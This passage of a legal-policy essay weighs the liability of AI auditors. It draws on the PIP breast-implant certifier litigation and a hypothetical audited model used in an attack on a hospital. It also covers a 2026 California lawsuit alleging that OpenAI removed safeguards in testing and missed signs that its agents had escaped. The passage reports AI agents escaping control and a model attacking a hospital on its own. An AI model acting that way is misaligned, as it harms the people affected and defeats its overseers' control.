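An AI auditor's liability would thus depend partly on what it had agreed to do. An auditor hired to test whether a model can attack hospitals has a much closer connection to a patient harmed in such an attack than one hired to check whether a framework includes every required heading. This could encourage auditors to accept only narrow work, which would limit their liability but leave more risks unexamined.

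### The PIP breast implants

European courts have faced these problems in a case about a medical certifier. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, made breast implants for 300,000 to 400,000 women. The implants needed outside approval before PIP could sell them in the EU, and PIP hired TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier, to provide it.

TÜV examined PIP's quality system and the implants' design file, which specified an approved silicone. Between 1998 and 2008, it inspected PIP's premises eight times, always with advance notice. It didn't test the implants or look at the business records that might have shown what PIP was buying.

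PIP was filling many of the implants with cheaper industrial silicone. Its founder, Jean-Claude Mas, later told police that he had ordered staff to hide this from TÜV. French inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010, and a court convicted Mas in 2013. By then PIP had gone out of business, so many of the women sought compensation from TÜV. The certifier replied that PIP had deceived it too, and that its job was to check the quality system and documents, not the silicone.

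One of the women, Elisabeth Schmitt, sued TÜV in Germany for €40,000. She argued that TÜV would have discovered the fraud if it had checked invoices and delivery notes. The German courts asked the EU Court of Justice what European law required of a certifier, and the EU court answered in February 2017 in case C-219/15.

The court held that certifiers had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. But if a certifier had evidence that a device might not meet the rules, it had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. The court also said that certification was meant to protect the people who use the devices, but it left the question of when they could sue to national law.

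National courts then reached different results. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim in June 2017 because she hadn't shown that TÜV had evidence of a problem. In France, a commercial court in Toulon found TÜV liable in 2013, but an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence overturned that judgment in 2015. France's highest civil court annulled the Aix ruling in 2018 and sent the case to Paris. The Paris Court of Appeal found TÜV negligent in May 2021, 11 years after inspectors discovered the fraud.

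The EU court's rule about evidence of a problem would suit AI audits. An auditor who sees from a log that the developer's filter was off for a week shouldn't be able to ignore the lapse because the contract covers only written procedures. But the rule doesn't cover evidence the auditor never sees. An auditor who announces every visit and reads only what the developer provides may avoid both the evidence and the duty to follow it up. Liability therefore works better if the law also sets minimum checks. For example, the medical device rules the EU adopted in 2017 require certifiers to make an unannounced visit at least once every five years.

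### When a designated auditor is wrong

Suppose the auditor in the hospital example was an IVO designated by California and missed an attack method that other teams routinely tested. How would California law treat each party?

The developer is still the most obvious defendant. The audit is evidence that the developer took care, but the patient can counter it by showing that the developer limited the auditor's access, changed the filter afterwards or knew of the flaw. The developer might argue that the attacker alone was responsible, but a court could reject this if the developer had predicted such attacks in its own framework. If the model had broken into the hospital on its own, the developer couldn't use the model's autonomy as a defence. California's AB 316 has ruled out that defence since January 2026, although a developer can still dispute whether it caused the harm (California Senate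 Judiciary Committee, *AB 316 (Krell)*, 2025).

The auditor isn't liable merely for being wrong, since even a careful audit misses some dangers. Skipping a routine test is better evidence of negligence, but the patient must also show that the mistake led to her injury. Suppose a competent audit would have had a 70% chance of finding the flaw, and the developer, if told, would have had a 60% chance of fixing it in time. Then a competent audit would have had only a 42% chance of preventing the attack (0.7 × 0.6). Civil courts usually ask whether something is more likely than not, so she could lose even if the auditor had plainly done bad work. This problem would largely disappear if a failed audit automatically stopped the release.

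The hospital's claim for lost business is weaker than the patient's claim, because *Bily* limits who can sue over financial loss. The hospital would have to show that the auditor specifically meant to influence hospitals, and a public summary with no particular audience probably wouldn't be enough. The developer could sue under its contract with the auditor, but the contract may cap the auditor's liability at the fee.

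California would probably pay no damages. Under GovBuddy's text of SB 813, the law does not amount to state endorsement of any AI system, and separate legislation generally protects public bodies from claims over the licences and certificates they issue. That seems defensible as a rule about damages, since the agency judges auditors and never sees the model. The agency is still politically answerable for designating an incompetent auditor, or for keeping one after complaints.

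Users could be defendants or victims. A company that deploys the model can cite the audit to show that it chose the model carefully, but this won't protect it if its own staff saw warning signs, as in the committee's self-driving example. The hospital was a victim, but if it unreasonably left its monitors online, a court could reduce its compensation, and the patient could sue the hospital too.

Full liability for every loss would probably drive small auditors out of the field, while immunity would remove one of the few pressures on them to be careful. Lawmakers could instead require auditors to carry insurance and cap their liability for honest negligence, with no cap for reports they know to be false. The developer would then owe the rest of the patient's compensation, even if only the auditor was careless. This would apply the principle of *Maloney* to AI and make the patient less dependent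 on the auditor's ability to pay. Developers could recover part of the cost from careless auditors, up to the cap.

### OpenAI in court

No case about harm caused by an audited AI system has reached a verdict. The closest lawsuit is California's against OpenAI, which state attorney general Rob Bonta filed on 16 November 2026. It concerns how the company tested its own models before and during the Hugging Face attack, not a product that an outside auditor had approved.

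According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, Bonta claims that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law, partly by misleading people about the safety of its testing. He also claims that the testing created a public nuisance, meaning a harm to a considerable number of people. The 80 incidents he cites are losses of control that OpenAI reported, not confirmed attacks.

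The state wants court orders changing OpenAI's practices, the return of any profits from misconduct, and $2,500 from each defendant per violation. If each of the 80 incidents counted as one violation by each of the two named OpenAI entities, the fines would total only $400,000, although a court could count violations differently. The orders and the return of profits therefore probably matter more to OpenAI than the fines.

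The introduction to California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says that developers "bear the responsibility" for developing models safely and that other organizations shouldn't have to pay to protect themselves from unsafe experiments. Bonta alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards during testing, missed signs that agents had escaped and broke its own internal policies.

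Outside evaluation has come up in the dispute mainly in OpenAI's public response. The Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes company spokesman Drew Pusateri, who listed publishing independent reports among the steps OpenAI had taken since the attack. He also said the suit singled out OpenAI over a problem every major lab has identified.

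Those reports may help OpenAI show that it responded openly, but they can't show that it was careful beforehand. METR's investigation didn't assess whether the company's safeguards were effective, and OpenAI announced its agreements with four evaluators only after Bonta had sued. An independent audit from June confirming that the test environment was secure would have helped OpenAI much more. It could have made the claim about misleading statements harder to prove, though the nuisance claim might have survived, since the agents got out anyway.

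Outside advice can also count against a developer. In a separate suit over harm to ChatGPT's users, the Florida Attorney General alleges that OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, disregarded repeated warnings from experts inside and outside the company, and seeks to hold Altman personally liable. If such claims succeed, developers will have more reason to act on evaluators' advice, but some may decide it is safer not to seek it. Courts could discourage this by treating a developer's refusal to seek an outside audit as evidence of carelessness. SB 813 doesn't forbid that, since it bars liability only when the sole basis is a failure to meet its standards.
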